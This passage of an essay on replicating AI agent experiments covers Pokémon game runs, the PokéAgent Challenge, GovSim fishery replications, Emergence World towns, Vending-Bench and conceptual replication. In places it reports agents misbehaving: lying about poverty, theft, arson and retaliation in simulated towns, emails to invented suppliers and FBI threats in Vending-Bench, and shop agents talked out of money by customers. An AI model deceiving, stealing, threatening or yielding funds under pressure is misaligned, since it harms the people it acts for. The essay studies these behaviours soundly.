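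Claude Plays Pokémon has tested more model generations than any of these comparisons, but its scaffold kept changing. *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon* follows three models through *Pokémon Red*. Opus 4.5 needed 29,000 steps to reach the Silph Co. office tower and another 50,000 to get through it, because it kept ignoring a key card lying on the floor. It needed 112,000 steps for a later mansion. Opus 4.6 reached the last dungeon, Victory Road, in about 30,000 steps, then stayed there for months because it couldn't work out where to push the boulders. Opus 4.7 finished the game in May 2026.

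Before that last run, Hershey had added a tool for zooming in on the screen and another for saving screenshots. Opus 4.7 could also send more button presses in one turn, so its step count isn't comparable with those of earlier runs. Other changes had weakened the scaffold, such as removing a second Claude that criticised the first. The zoom tool probably wasn't decisive, since Opus 4.7 could see the boulder switches without it. Luck may also have helped, because the agent never owned a Pokémon that could dig its way out of a cave. Earlier Claudes had used one to leave when stuck, which undid their progress on the puzzles.

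Running Opus 4.6 in the newer scaffold would be the obvious check. No such run was known when Opus 4.7 won, and the reason given was that the game is too long and expensive to play repeatedly. Opus 4.7 is very likely the better player, but the record isn't enough to determine how much of the difference came from the model.

An outside experimenter tried one basic scaffold, derived from Anthropic's, on models from three companies. *Running Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and o3 on Pokémon Red* describes how the experimenter added more and more help, partly to avoid paying about $1,500 for the 50,000 steps that Claude might need to get through a single cave. The cleaned-up code is public, and its description, *Open Source LLM Pokémon Scaffold*, reports that a path-finding tool, a critic and a list of checkpoints help only somewhat.

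### Less help in 2026

Newer models have finished the games with less support. In early 2026 Gemini completed *Pokémon Blue* again, this time without the ready-made map, the path-finding helper or the boulder helper, although it could still write its own path-finding code. Anthropic then announced that Claude Fable 5 had beaten *Pokémon FireRed*, a remake of *Red*, using a "minimal, vision-only harness".

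Anthropic published no code, step count or number of attempts for its vision-only Pokémon run, so the blogger qingze built a scaffold from the company's description and reported the result in *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*. On each turn, Fable 5 received one screenshot and its own notes, and could only press buttons or rewrite the notes. The game kept running while the model was reasoning. In July 2026, Fable 5 won the first badge after 1,785 turns, at a cost of $65.40. The run confirms that Fable 5 can make progress from screenshots alone, but it stopped at 2,000 turns and did not test whether the model can win the other seven badges. It was also a single run, on a Chinese translation of the game.

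As with Vending-Bench 2, a model may know the test from its training data. At turn 78, Fable 5 wrote in its notes that it would need to collect "Oak's Parcel", an item the game did not mention for another 141 turns. Its instructions had told it to trust only the screen and its notes. In *Pokémon Crystal*, with the same scaffold, the model spent 763 turns over three attempts without crossing the first route. qingze concludes that Fable 5 plays well where its memory of the game is detailed. The parcel note is strong evidence that the model was remembering the game, but the *Crystal* result is weaker evidence because that route may be harder to read from pixels.

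A minimal scaffold can also perform well. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that people can solve without instructions. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that score for Claude Opus 5 in the company's own scaffold, compared with a listed score of 30.16%. The company promotes the scaffold to developers, and its test ran under different rules from the official one. But the gap of nearly 70 points with the same model is larger than most gaps between model generations.

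### The PokéAgent Challenge

Karten, Grigsby and colleagues set up the PokéAgent Challenge because the separate Pokémon projects could not be compared. It was a competition at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2025, and the organisers have since released the test for anyone to run. One track consists of battles between players, and the other is a race through the opening of *Pokémon Emerald*, from the starting town to the first gym leader.

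Every entrant in the race plays the same game to the same finish line, with the same 15 milestones along the way. The game runs in real time for everyone, so a slow model loses time with every decision. The organisers' software supplies the screen and a few facts about the player's team, such as its health and levels, but not the state of puzzles or the items the player carries. Entrants rank by milestones reached, then by time. They choose everything else, including the model, tools, memory and any extra training.

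Of 22 teams with valid entries, six finished.

| | Time to first badge | Approach |
|---|---|---|
| Top human speedrunner | 18 minutes | |
| Heatz (1st) | 40 minutes | Small networks trained from scripts that a language model wrote |
| Hamburg PokéRunners (2nd) | 1 hour 15 minutes | Network trained by trial and error |
| Average human player | 1 hour 22 minutes | |
| Anthonys (3rd) | 1 hour 29 minutes | Language model with path-finding and instructions for each phase |
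| Deepest (5th) | 2 hours 4 minutes | Language model with a guidebook and path-finding |

The ranking depends on the measure. Deepest needed 649 actions, the fewest of any finisher, while Heatz needed 1,608 but made each one much faster. Entrants also had different information, despite the shared rules. Anthonys read the walkable tiles from the game's memory, whereas Deepest used only tiles its agent had already seen. The table therefore ranks whole systems, as the organisers acknowledge, and can't show which language model plays best.

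The organisers tested that separately by running five leading models in their own scaffold. Gemini 3 Flash was fastest, averaging about 2 hours 24 minutes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also finished, but its times ranged from 6 hours 25 minutes to 20 hours 45 minutes. The model, scaffold and game were identical across the Sonnet runs, so the threefold difference came from chance, including small differences in server response times, and a single run could have produced either figure.

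Karten and colleagues also found that leading models made almost no progress without a scaffold, and that general-purpose coding scaffolds such as Claude Code lost track of the game. They concluded that models need a scaffold to make any progress. That was reasonable for the models of 2025, but it is already out of date. Fable 5 won its badge with little more than screenshots and notes, and a later Gemini model did well on a longer stretch of *Emerald* with a very plain scaffold.

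### *Voyager* in Minecraft

The 2023 project *Voyager* had already separated model from scaffold in a game. Guanzhi Wang and colleagues used GPT-4 to write short programs that controlled a character in Minecraft, a game about gathering materials and building things. The scaffold suggested the next task, tested each program in the game and stored the ones that worked for reuse. The agent's goal was to discover as many different things as possible, and it found 63 kinds of item in 160 rounds of prompting.

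Wang and colleagues then changed one part at a time. When GPT-3.5 wrote the programs, its code was so much worse that the agent found less than a fifth as many items, even with the same scaffold. Replacing the suggested tasks with random ones cut the number of items by 93%, and removing the step in which the model checked its own success cut it by 73%. Chance mattered too, since only one of three runs with the full setup produced diamond tools.

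The original team ran these tests. No independent repeat with other models is nearly as well documented, and later Minecraft projects such as Project Sid, which simulated whole societies, had different aims. Outsiders who swap in a current model would learn whether the scaffold still helps, but to check the original numbers they would need the GPT-4 snapshot from early 2023 and matching versions of Minecraft and the software that controls the character.

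### Two models, two scaffolds, several runs

Wang and colleagues changed only the model, then only the scaffold. A crossed design, which runs every model in every scaffold, also shows whether a scaffold's value depends on the model.

*Continual Harness* compared two scaffolds on three models from the Gemini 3 family. The plain scaffold gave the model screenshots, a text map of the visible area and buttons. The second started the same way, but at regular intervals the model reread its recent play and rewrote its own instructions, notes, scripts and helper agents. Each pairing of model and scaffold played *Pokémon Emerald* at least three times, for 24 hours a run, with 31 milestones marking progress up to the third gym. The table gives the median share of milestones reached and the median cost.

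| | Plain scaffold | Self-revising scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98%, $215 | 100%, $130 |
| Flash | 77%, $30 | 80%, $42 (starting from an earlier run's scaffold) |
| Flash-Lite | 20%, $11 | 3–13%, similar or higher cost |

The self-revising scaffold made the strongest model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, about 40% cheaper, did little for the middle one and made the weakest, Flash-Lite, worse. Researchers who tested only Pro would have reached the opposite conclusion about the scaffold from those who tested only Flash-Lite. On *Pokémon Red*, runs that started with the scaffold from an earlier run reached every milestone more efficiently than runs that started from nothing. Anyone repeating an experiment with such a scaffold should therefore report whether the second run reused anything from the first.

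Most groups could run a smaller version. Suppose a group runs an old and a new model, each in both a plain and a rich scaffold, five times per combination, and records the average number of hours to the third badge. These numbers are fictional.

| | Plain scaffold | Rich scaffold | Saved by the rich scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 60 hours | 30 hours | 30 hours |
| New model | 25 hours | 20 hours | 5 hours |
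| Saved by the new model | 35 hours | 10 hours | |

The rich scaffold saves the old model 30 hours and the new model only five. The difference between those savings is the interaction:

(60 − 30) − (25 − 20) = 25 hours

The difference between two cells has a standard error of σ × √(2/n), where n is the number of runs per cell. The interaction combines four cells, so its standard error is σ × √(4/n). With a standard deviation of 10 hours and five runs per cell, those errors are 6.3 and 8.9 hours. The 30-hour saving is clearly real, and the 25-hour interaction, at 2.8 times its standard error, is probably real too. The five-hour saving with the new model could easily be due to chance, and detecting a saving that small would take about 64 runs per cell.

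If the group had changed the model and the software around it at once, as Zhang did between the two *Blue* runs and Hershey did between Opus 4.6 and 4.7, it would have seen only the total drop from 60 hours to 20. The new model could account for 35 of those 40 hours or just 10, depending on which change the group counts first, and no number of extra runs of the same two combinations would settle the split.

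The experimenters should freeze both scaffolds beforehand and spend equal effort preparing each model for them. They also need a rule for agents that get stuck. Opus 4.6 never left Victory Road, so it has no finishing time, and leaving such runs out of the average finishing time would favor the model that fails most. Counting the milestones each agent reaches within a fixed time avoids this. At the prices in the *Continual Harness* experiments, twenty 24-hour runs with Gemini 3.1 Pro would cost between $2,600 and $4,300.

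## Re-running simulated societies from shared code

Researchers who build a simulated society write its whole world, so they can share it with anyone who wants to repeat the experiment. Another team could start the same town from the same point with the same rules, without needing real customers, donors or a stock exchange. A published environment of this kind, with its rules and scoring, is a shared setup. Outside teams have re-run one such society, a simulated fishery, at least three times. Most other simulated societies are only partly available outside the group that made them.

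### What a shared setup has to fix

| Part of the setup | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Environment code | Outsiders rebuild the world from a description, and each guess can change the result |
| Prompts | Small differences in wording change how the agents behave |
| Tools | An extra tool can prevent the very mistake that made the original famous |
| Models behind other characters | Suppliers, officials or judges respond differently to the same agent |
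| Outside data feeds | Agents in the two runs react to different news, weather or search results |
| Budget and length | A shorter run ends before slow failures appear |
| Scoring | Two teams count the same events differently |
| Model snapshot | The repeat tests a different model under the old name |

The models behind background characters are easy to overlook. Each town in Akkil and colleagues' Emergence World has ten resident agents and four hidden agents that keep the town running. The hidden agents process proposals at the town hall, write a daily newspaper, review blog posts and check code that residents want to add to the town's tools. Residents gain influence by publishing blog posts, so a stricter reviewer would make it harder for all of them to gain influence. The published list of models covers only the ten residents.

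Model names need the same care. Akkil and colleagues list Google's model as a "preview" and Anthropic's as "default", and either company could later apply its label to an updated model.

### Five fishermen and a lake

GovSim (Governance of the Commons Simulation) is the simulated society that outside researchers have re-run most thoroughly. Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Cooperate or Collapse* and published the code. Five agents, all running on the same model, share a lake that holds at most 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents privately choose their catches, learn what the others took, and talk in a group chat. The remaining fish double, up to the 100-ton limit. The lake collapses if the stock falls below five tons, and a run succeeds if the lake lasts 12 months.

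If the lake holds h tons and the agents catch x tons between them, the stock does not shrink as long as

2 × (h − x) ≥ h, which means x ≤ h / 2

If the lake starts full, the five agents can catch 50 tons a month, or 10 tons each, indefinitely. If each takes 20 tons in the first month, they empty the lake before they have talked to each other.

Piatti and colleagues also wrote versions about shepherds on a shared pasture and factory owners on a river, using the same arithmetic. They ran each of 15 models five times in each version. They set the temperature to zero but acknowledged that some randomness remained. They list dated snapshots of the models. A full run cost between $0.30 with Claude 3 Haiku and $30 with GPT-4.

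Most groups ruined the resource in the first month. GPT-4o did best, succeeding in 8 of 15 runs. It succeeded in all five fishery runs but only two of the river runs and one of the pasture runs. GPT-4-turbo also succeeded in all five fishery runs but never on the pasture. Piatti and colleagues suggest that the fishery is easier because the agents have to think about only one quantity, fish, instead of two, such as sheep and grass.

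They then tested universalization, the idea from moral philosophy of asking what would happen if everybody acted the same way. They added a sentence to each agent's memory saying that the stock would shrink next month if everyone took more than a certain number of tons. Groups with the sentence survived four months longer on average.

### The Amsterdam repeat

In *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) at the University of Amsterdam repeated the fishery simulation. The published code relied on outdated software and its setup files didn't work, so they repaired their own copy. The original team fixed its files after hearing from them. Because Curvo and colleagues had about 70 hours of computing time and paid the AI companies' fees themselves, they left out the pasture and river simulations, ran each condition three times instead of five, and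 tested eight of the 15 models. They otherwise kept the published configuration, so the study was a direct and independent replication on a smaller scale.

GPT-4-turbo's lake lasted all 12 months in both studies. The table gives the average number of months for the other seven models.

| | Ordinary prompt, original | Ordinary prompt, repeat | With the extra sentence, original | With the extra sentence, repeat |
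|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 8.0 | 12.0 |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.0 | 2.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.0 | 2.0 | 8.0 | 12.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 4.4 | 6.7 |
| Llama-2-13B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

Curvo and colleagues concluded that both claims they tested had held. Only the largest models sustained the lake without the extra sentence, and adding it let several weaker models do so too. The table supports both claims, but their choice of models made the first one easy to confirm. In the original fishery, each of the eight models they chose had either succeeded in all five runs or failed in all five. They left out the models with mixed results, which were Claude 3 Opus (three successes in five), Qwen-110B (two) and GPT-4 (one). The original headline figure of 53% also came mostly from failures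 on the pasture and the river, which the Amsterdam team did not run.

The exact figures agree less well. With the extra sentence, Llama-3-8B succeeded in one of five original runs and in all three repeats. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 14% for that difference, so chance could explain it. Chance is a less likely explanation for GPT-3.5, whose agents caught an average of 42 tons each in the original runs and 89 tons each in the repeat. Two of the five original groups failed, but even if they caught as little as the rules allow, the three survivors averaged at most about 57 tons per agent. The GPT-3.5 agents therefore fished quite differently in Amsterdam, and the reason is unclear from the two studies.

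In their repeat, Curvo and colleagues list average catches of 26 to 33 tons per agent for five models whose lakes lasted one month, which is impossible under the game's rules. Five agents who empty a 100-ton lake in the first month catch 20 tons each on average, the figure Piatti and colleagues report for groups that failed at once. Either Curvo and colleagues calculated the total differently or their table contains an error. The discrepancy doesn't affect which groups survived.

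They also extended the experiment in four ways:

- **New models.** DeepSeek-V3 kept the lake alive without help, while GPT-4o mini needed the extra sentence.
- **Japanese instructions.** The team expected a more cooperative result and found no significant change. GPT-4o lasted 11 months instead of 12. DeepSeek-V3 still survived, but its average catch fell from 119 tons to 86.
- **Rubbish instead of fish.** The agents share a house and must take out enough rubbish to keep it habitable. Three Llama models and GPT-4o mini, which had all ruined the lake, succeeded in every run.
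- **Mixed groups.** Four DeepSeek-V3 agents and one GPT-4o mini agent succeeded in all runs. With two GPT-4o mini agents, one run in three succeeded, and with three or four the lake usually failed in the first month.

Curvo and colleagues explain the rubbish result by loss aversion, the tendency to try harder to avoid a loss than to make a gain. A simpler explanation is that some models tend to choose large numbers, which would empty the lake in one task and clean the house in the other. Researchers could check this by rewriting the rubbish task so that choosing a large number does harm.

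### Why the extra sentence works

Two more groups of researchers have repeated GovSim. Van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, replicated the results "to a large degree", including the advantage of larger models. They also tested models trained to reason at length before answering, which did better than general-purpose models of similar size.

The other group, Silverio and colleagues (2026), tested recent small models in *Reproducibility Study* and disagreed with the original claim that only the largest models succeed. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, with about 14 billion parameters, sustained its resource. That model didn't exist in 2024, so its success doesn't contradict the original result, but it does limit the claim to one generation of models.

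Silverio and colleagues also found that the extra sentence helps, but they traced most of the benefit to the number in it. With a full lake, the sentence in effect sets a limit of 10 tons per agent. An agent can copy that number without any moral reasoning and without working it out, which was the step that weaker models had failed at. Prompts with explicit numbers consistently did better than abstract ethical ones. Van Erven and colleagues similarly found that older models gained a lot from explicit limits, while newer ones coped better when the limits were only implied.

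The Amsterdam team confirmed that the sentence works by rerunning it unchanged, which could not show why it works. Rerunning shared code repeats any ambiguity in the original experiment, and only a changed version can expose it. Garcia and colleagues (2025) made a similar extra comparison when they repeated a multi-agent negotiation test in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness"*. They found that in many scenarios a single agent did about as well as a group of agents that negotiated.

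### New experiments on the same lake

Other researchers now use GovSim to study their own questions. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tests how relationships assigned to the agents affect their cooperation. It keeps the 12 months and the original measures, but uses newer models, groups of three as well as five, and a temperature of 0.8. A difference between its GovSim scores and those from 2024 could come from any of these changes.

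Rehm (2026) went further in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* by letting the agents write laws as short computer programs, test them and vote on them. A passed law can limit catches, move money or expel a member. Rehm also added hunger. Each agent needs seven tons a month, draws on savings if it falls short, and drops out for good when the savings run out.

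Rehm ran eight models five times each with and without law-making, and matched the runs in pairs by seed. When fish were plentiful, the share of groups that lasted 12 months without anyone starving rose from 52.5% to 75%. In 25 of the 40 pairs, law-making made no difference to that outcome. In the other 15, the group with laws did better 12 times and the group without them three times. If laws had no effect, those 15 pairs should split like coin tosses, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 3 has a probability of

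2 × [C(15, 0) + C(15, 1) + C(15, 2) + C(15, 3)] / 2¹⁵ = 1,152 / 32,768 ≈ 3.5%

Rehm made six comparisons of this sort, though, which makes it likelier that one would look significant by luck. After a standard correction the p-value is 21%, so confirming a benefit from law-making would take more runs. When the lake couldn't feed everyone, the share was 0% without laws and 2.5% with them.

Another result from the same study rests on far more data, nearly 2,400 votes. Rehm showed the models slightly different versions of one law that would expel an agent. It passed 8% of the time when the preview named the agent who would be expelled and 55% when the expulsion lay in the future. The votes were easy to collect because they took place outside the full simulation. Like the replayed trading decisions of Barton and colleagues, they leave out the events that would have led up to each choice.

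### Five towns, fifteen days

Emergence World is far larger than GovSim. Each of its towns has more than 40 places and over 120 tools, and Akkil and colleagues ran five towns of ten agents for 15 days. Four towns each ran on a different model, and the fifth mixed all four. Agents start with three credits, earn more by convincing their neighbours that they have achieved something, and spend them to restore their energy. An agent dies when its energy reaches zero or when the others vote to remove it.

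| Town | Alive at the end | Crimes, according to the launch post | Confirmed lies | Self-government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 18 | 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% in favour |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 5 | Moderate voting |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0, after about four days | 183 | 4 | Few proposals |
| GPT-5-mini | 0, within seven days | 2 | 0 | No votes |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | 12 | Most votes of any town, often split |

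The lies were mostly false claims of poverty by agents begging for credits while they still had some. Akkil and colleagues checked them against the record of credit transfers. They left out 11 false statements in the Claude town that belonged to experiments the agents had announced. The Claude town still had the most confirmed lies. Angelo (2026) called Claude the safest in the headline of the Fortune article *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society*, which was true of crimes but not of lies. The comparison is rough, because agents in the Grok town had only four days to lie, and one false claim sent to five neighbours counts as five.

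The crime figures also depend on the prompt, which states that agents can restore their influence through physical dominance, such as punching or intimidation, and that violence is criminal. This wording may lead one model to avoid violence and another to use it. Akkil and colleagues included tools for theft, assault and arson to create moral dilemmas. Nobody has reported how many crimes the Gemini and Grok agents would commit without the remark about dominance.

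The study also became known for the claim that peaceful agents pick up bad habits from violent neighbours. In the launch post, Claude agents "adopted coercive tactics" in the mixed town. In the paper, the town's two Claude agents committed three violations in 8,168 actions, all by one agent named Kade. After a Gemini agent named Flora had burned down Kade's home twice, Kade threatened Flora once and stole from it twice. This is only one agent's retaliation in one run. The figures for Grok suggest a larger effect in the opposite direction, with violations in 4.6% of actions in the all-Grok town and 0.4% in the mixed one.

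Akkil and colleagues ran each configuration "several times" and report that the numbers varied but the general character of each town stayed the same. They published one representative run per town and say they make no statistical claims about which model is better. Their caution is right, since each town is a single observation of how such a society turns out. If every repeat did produce a peaceful Claude town and a violent Gemini town, luck would be an unlikely explanation for the contrast. But they don't state the number of repeats, and the published logs cover only the representative runs, so outsiders can't check the consistency.

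No outside group appears to have published a re-run of the five towns by December 2026. The agents run on an internal framework at Emergence AI, the company behind the project, so an outside group would probably have to rebuild that framework first.

### Three totals for one town

Anyone who repeated the mixed town would first have to choose which of three crime totals to compare with. The launch post gives 352. The paper's breakdown by agent adds up to 237 violations, 216 of them by two Gemini agents. An appendix gives 600, from an AI classifier that read every logged action. Akkil and colleagues warn that the classifier counts failed attempts and agents' own mentions of past crimes. The 352 may also include some attempts or threats that the 237 leaves out. Fortune repeated the launch post's figures for the Gemini, Grok and GPT-5-mini towns but gave no number for the mixed one.

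If a repeat produced 300 crimes, it would be 15% below the first figure, 27% above the second and half the third. The paper also gives Flora's arson count as 28 in one place and 56 in another. The logs record every tool call, so an outsider could resolve these discrepancies before paying for a new run. They could write down a rule, such as counting only successful punches, thefts and arsons, and apply it to the existing logs.

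### Smallville and Project Sid

Simulated towns of this kind go back to Smallville, which Joon Sung Park and colleagues at Stanford built in 2023. Its 25 characters store memories, rate their importance and periodically draw conclusions from them. In the best-known episode, the researchers gave one character the idea of holding a Valentine's Day party. The characters spread the news in conversation, and five of the twelve invited came.

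Park and colleagues published the code, and other researchers have borrowed its design. GovSim's fishermen, for example, use an agent architecture based on it. But no outside team seems to have published a series of runs showing how often guests turn up to the party. The original code also calls text-davinci-003, a model that OpenAI shut down in January 2024. Anyone who runs Smallville today has to substitute a newer model, so they can learn whether invitations still spread but not whether five guests was a typical result in 2023.

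Project Sid, which the startup Altera presented in 2024, put large groups of agents into Minecraft. Akkil and colleagues report that it lasted four hours of real time, or 12 days in the game, and that its agents took up specialised roles and spread a religion. Altera published a technical report but does not appear to have released the software that controlled the agents, and the findings still rest on the company's own account of its runs.

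### A rebuilt vending business

When code is missing, outsiders can write their own version. elizaOS did this for the original Vending-Bench because it could not find the test in Andon Labs' public repositories. Andon Labs may have since shared the code or may give it to researchers who ask.

The rebuild keeps the original's starting balance, daily fee, machine size, memory and message limits, and bankruptcy rule. Other parts differ.

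| | Original | elizaOS's version |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Until the message limit or bankruptcy | 90 simulated days, unless the user changes it |
| Wholesalers | GPT-4o writes their emails | Fixed rules read the order and quote from a catalogue |
| Web search | Live results from Perplexity | Stored answers |
| Filling the machine | The agent instructs a sub-agent | The agent does it directly |
| Shortcuts | None | A summary of cash, stock and pending orders, and a list of suppliers |

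With fixed wholesalers and stored search results, the environment responds the same way to the same action, so differences between runs come mainly from the agent. But the shortcuts remove some of the original difficulty. An agent that can check its stock and pending orders in one step is less likely to try to fill the machine before a delivery has arrived, which was the mistake behind most of the original failures. elizaOS acknowledges that a run faithful to the paper should avoid the shortcuts.

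The shorter default length could also hide failures. Some original runs went on for months, and a business that fails in its fifth month would look healthy after 90 days. elizaOS added automatic checks for known kinds of failure, such as emails to invented suppliers and threats to contact the FBI, so users can see whether the same problems appear. Somebody would need to run a few models in both versions and compare the rankings to find out whether the rebuild is a fair substitute. Without Andon Labs' code, the best available test is to run the rebuild with models whose results Andon Labs has already published.

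### Remembering instead of discovering

A simulated society might also produce the same result on every run because the models' training data describes the scenario. Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg raised this objection in 2025 against an experiment by Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli. In that experiment, pairs of agents chose names from a list and scored points when they matched, and groups gradually settled on one name. Barrie and Törnberg argued that language models can recognise this well-known coordination game and have learned its usual outcome. An outside observer can't tell whether a convention emerged from the agents' interactions or the models recalled it.

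Flint Ashery and colleagues replied that contamination is a concern for some experiments but doesn't rule out genuine group effects. In their runs, groups developed preferences for particular names that single agents had not shown, and the dynamics differed between models. Memory of a textbook result could explain why a group agrees, but it doesn't obviously explain which name the group agrees on. Downes and colleagues' rebuild of a similar game partly supports the reply. Changing the point of view in the instructions changed the outcome a great deal, and a model reproducing a memorized result should have been less sensitive to that change. The objection still applies to the finding that agents converge at all, which most resembles the textbook result.

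The same doubt applies to GovSim. The overfished commons is a famous example in economics, and GovSim's code, prompts and 10-ton answer have been online since 2024. If a small model from 2025 keeps the fish stock from collapsing, it may reason better than its predecessors or have seen the solution in training.

Changing the numbers would help to separate the two. Suppose the lake holds 120 tons and the remaining fish multiply by 1.5 each month instead of doubling. The largest sustainable catch is then

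120 × (1 − 1/1.5) = 40 tons, or 8 tons each

If a group kept to the remembered 10 tons each, the stock would fall from 120 tons to 105, then 82.5, then 48.75, and the lake would be empty in the fourth month. A group that worked out the limit would survive. Researchers could run the same model on both lakes and attribute any large gap to memory, as long as the unfamiliar arithmetic isn't much harder. They could check that by first asking each model to calculate the limit on its own.

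### What shared setups cost

A setup that anyone can run has to leave out most of what makes the real world difficult. Piatti and colleagues list their simple resources as a limitation, since real fisheries have changing growth rates and people with different interests. Akkil and colleagues kept live news and weather in their towns because real deployments involve unplanned events. Switching off these feeds makes a town more repeatable but less realistic. A team could check a result several times with the feeds off, then run the town once or twice with them on to see whether the result still appears.

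Publishing a test's code also makes the test more likely to leak into training data. Andon Labs' unpublished code might have protected Vending-Bench from this, but information about the test reached Claude Fable 5.2 through the published paper. Keeping the code secret prevents outsiders from repeating the test and may not keep models from learning it. A better compromise is to publish the code with a generator that draws new names, prices and capacities for each run, and to publish the numbers behind each result only afterwards.

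Software can stop working even when nobody changes it. GovSim's setup files needed repairs within about a year of the paper, and a less patient user than the Amsterdam students might have given up. Sharing the code also let outsiders improve it. When Piatti and colleagues released their own version of the mixed-model groups, Curvo and colleagues found a bug in it and proposed a fix. But a corrected version can give different results from the paper's version, and there are now at least two public copies of GovSim.

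Researchers can limit that damage by giving each release a version number and packaging the code in a container with the exact supporting software it used. Whenever they change something, they can also run one inexpensive model in both the old and new releases. At 2024 prices, five fishery runs with GPT-3.5 in each release would have cost about $5 in total. If the results differed, users would know that scores from before and after the change shouldn't be compared directly.

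## Testing the same claim with a different setup

Nobody can rerun the first Project Vend shop with the same model and equally inexperienced customers. But the best-known claim from it, that customers can talk an AI shopkeeper out of money, isn't specific to that model or office, so researchers can test it with another agent in another market. A conceptual replication like this can show that a finding holds for agents more widely, but a careless one can seem to confirm almost anything.

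### A procedure in five steps

The fictional business school with the simulated flower stalls, which wants to know whether late deliveries disrupt AI shopkeepers as one did in the library, could proceed as follows:

1. State the claim without its incidental details. The crisps, the library and the date don't matter. What remains is that an agent stops ordering from a supplier after one late delivery, even while its shelves empty.
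2. Name the conditions the claim needs. The agent must decide for itself when to order, and must have no easy alternative. A stall with ten wholesalers on call would not test the claim.
3. Predict a pattern that could fail to appear. "Some stalls will run out of flowers" is true of almost any set of stalls. "Stalls with one late delivery will stop ordering for three days more often than stalls without one" could easily turn out false.
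4. Change the rest, including the model, the scaffold, the goods and the customers.
5. Decide beforehand what counts as failure. With 20 stalls of each kind, the school might say that the claim holds if at least ten more of the late-delivery stalls stop ordering, and fails if no more than two extra do. Anything in between is indeterminate. The school also needs a rule for runs that don't test the claim, such as those in which the agent never notices the delay.

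The fifth step is the easiest to skip. If the school waits until it has found no effect to point out that crisps, unlike flowers, don't wilt, it has explained the result away.

### The dispute in psychology

Psychologists have argued about conceptual replications, which test the same claim with a different setup, since the early 2010s, when repeats of several famous experiments failed. *On the scientific superiority of conceptual replications for scientific progress* (Crandall and Sherman, 2016) defends them and describes the choice between direct and conceptual replication as a conflict of values. A direct replication raises confidence in one procedure, while a conceptual replication raises confidence in the theory behind it. A direct replication also repeats the original's flaws. Rerunning the original Vending-Bench would again show agents failing after they try to stock goods that have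 not arrived, but it wouldn't show whether long-running agents go wrong in general or only in that situation.

Harold Pashler and Christine Harris objected in 2012 that conceptual replications mislead when journals prefer successes. People doubt the original study when a direct replication fails, but when a conceptual replication fails, they blame whatever the researchers changed, and the failure usually goes unpublished. Suppose the flower-stall claim is false, and 20 groups each test it with a different product at the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. The chance that at least one group finds an effect is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If only successes are published, readers will see the original study and a confirmation but none of the failures. The danger is greater with simulated agents, because one researcher can try 20 prompts or models in a few days and publish the one that worked.

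Earp and Trafimow (2015) argue in *Replication, falsification, and the crisis of confidence in social psychology* that an experiment tests a theory together with auxiliary assumptions, such as that the participants understood their instructions. A failed replication therefore shows only that the theory or at least one of the assumptions is false. If a flower-stall agent keeps ordering after a late delivery, the theory may be wrong, or the scaffold may have deleted the note about the delay. Researchers can read the agent's logs to find out which, an advantage over studies of people.

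Brian Nosek and Timothy Errington proposed in 2020 that scientists define a replication as a study for which any outcome would be diagnostic evidence about the earlier claim, rather than judge it by how closely it resembles the original. If the business school would count a success as support for the claim but dismiss a failure, its flower stalls are not a replication. Researchers can apply this test before paying for any runs.

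The philosopher Edouard Machery thinks the idea of conceptual replication is confused. On his account, a replication draws new samples from the same populations of participants, treatments, measurements and settings as the original. A study that draws from different populations extends the finding instead. At least one other philosopher has since defended conceptual replication. Applying Machery's account to agent studies requires deciding which population a model belongs to. Repeating Anthropic's shop experiment with Gemini would extend the finding if the original claim was about Claude, but replicate it if the claim was about language models in general.

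The original team is in the best position to say which changes in setup its claim should survive, and Daniel Simons, Yuichi Shoda and Stephen Lindsay suggested in 2017 that every paper should state the limits of its claims. Such a statement for Project Vend might have said that the result should hold for any chat model that sets prices and receives messages from customers, whatever the shop sells, but perhaps not for customers with no interest in testing AI. If it had, nobody could dismiss a contrary result from a bakery just because the bakery sells different goods.

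### Agents that customers can talk out of money

The general claim is that an agent managing someone else's money will give some of it up when the other side pressures it or invents facts. A test needs counterparties who can write to the agent and an agent with real power over the money. Customers talked Claude into losses when it ran a vending machine shop in Anthropic's offices and in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom, but the same two companies supplied the shop and its software both times. Anthropic suspects the weakness comes from training models to be helpful, which led them to run a business like a friend who wants to be nice.

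*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar claim with the roles reversed, so the agents under test are buyers. Microsoft researchers built this simulated market and published its code. Each buyer acts for a customer who wants, for example, a certain dish from a restaurant with live music. It searches a directory, writes to restaurants, compares offers and pays, while other agents answer for the restaurants. The larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses, and a second set of markets sells contractors' services instead of meals.

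The score for each purchase is the customer's utility,

U = V × F − P

where P is the price paid, V is what the order is worth to the customer, and F is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. Bansal and colleagues set V at twice the average price of the items. A customer whose order averages $20 therefore gains $22 from a suitable meal at $18, and loses $18 if the restaurant has no live music.

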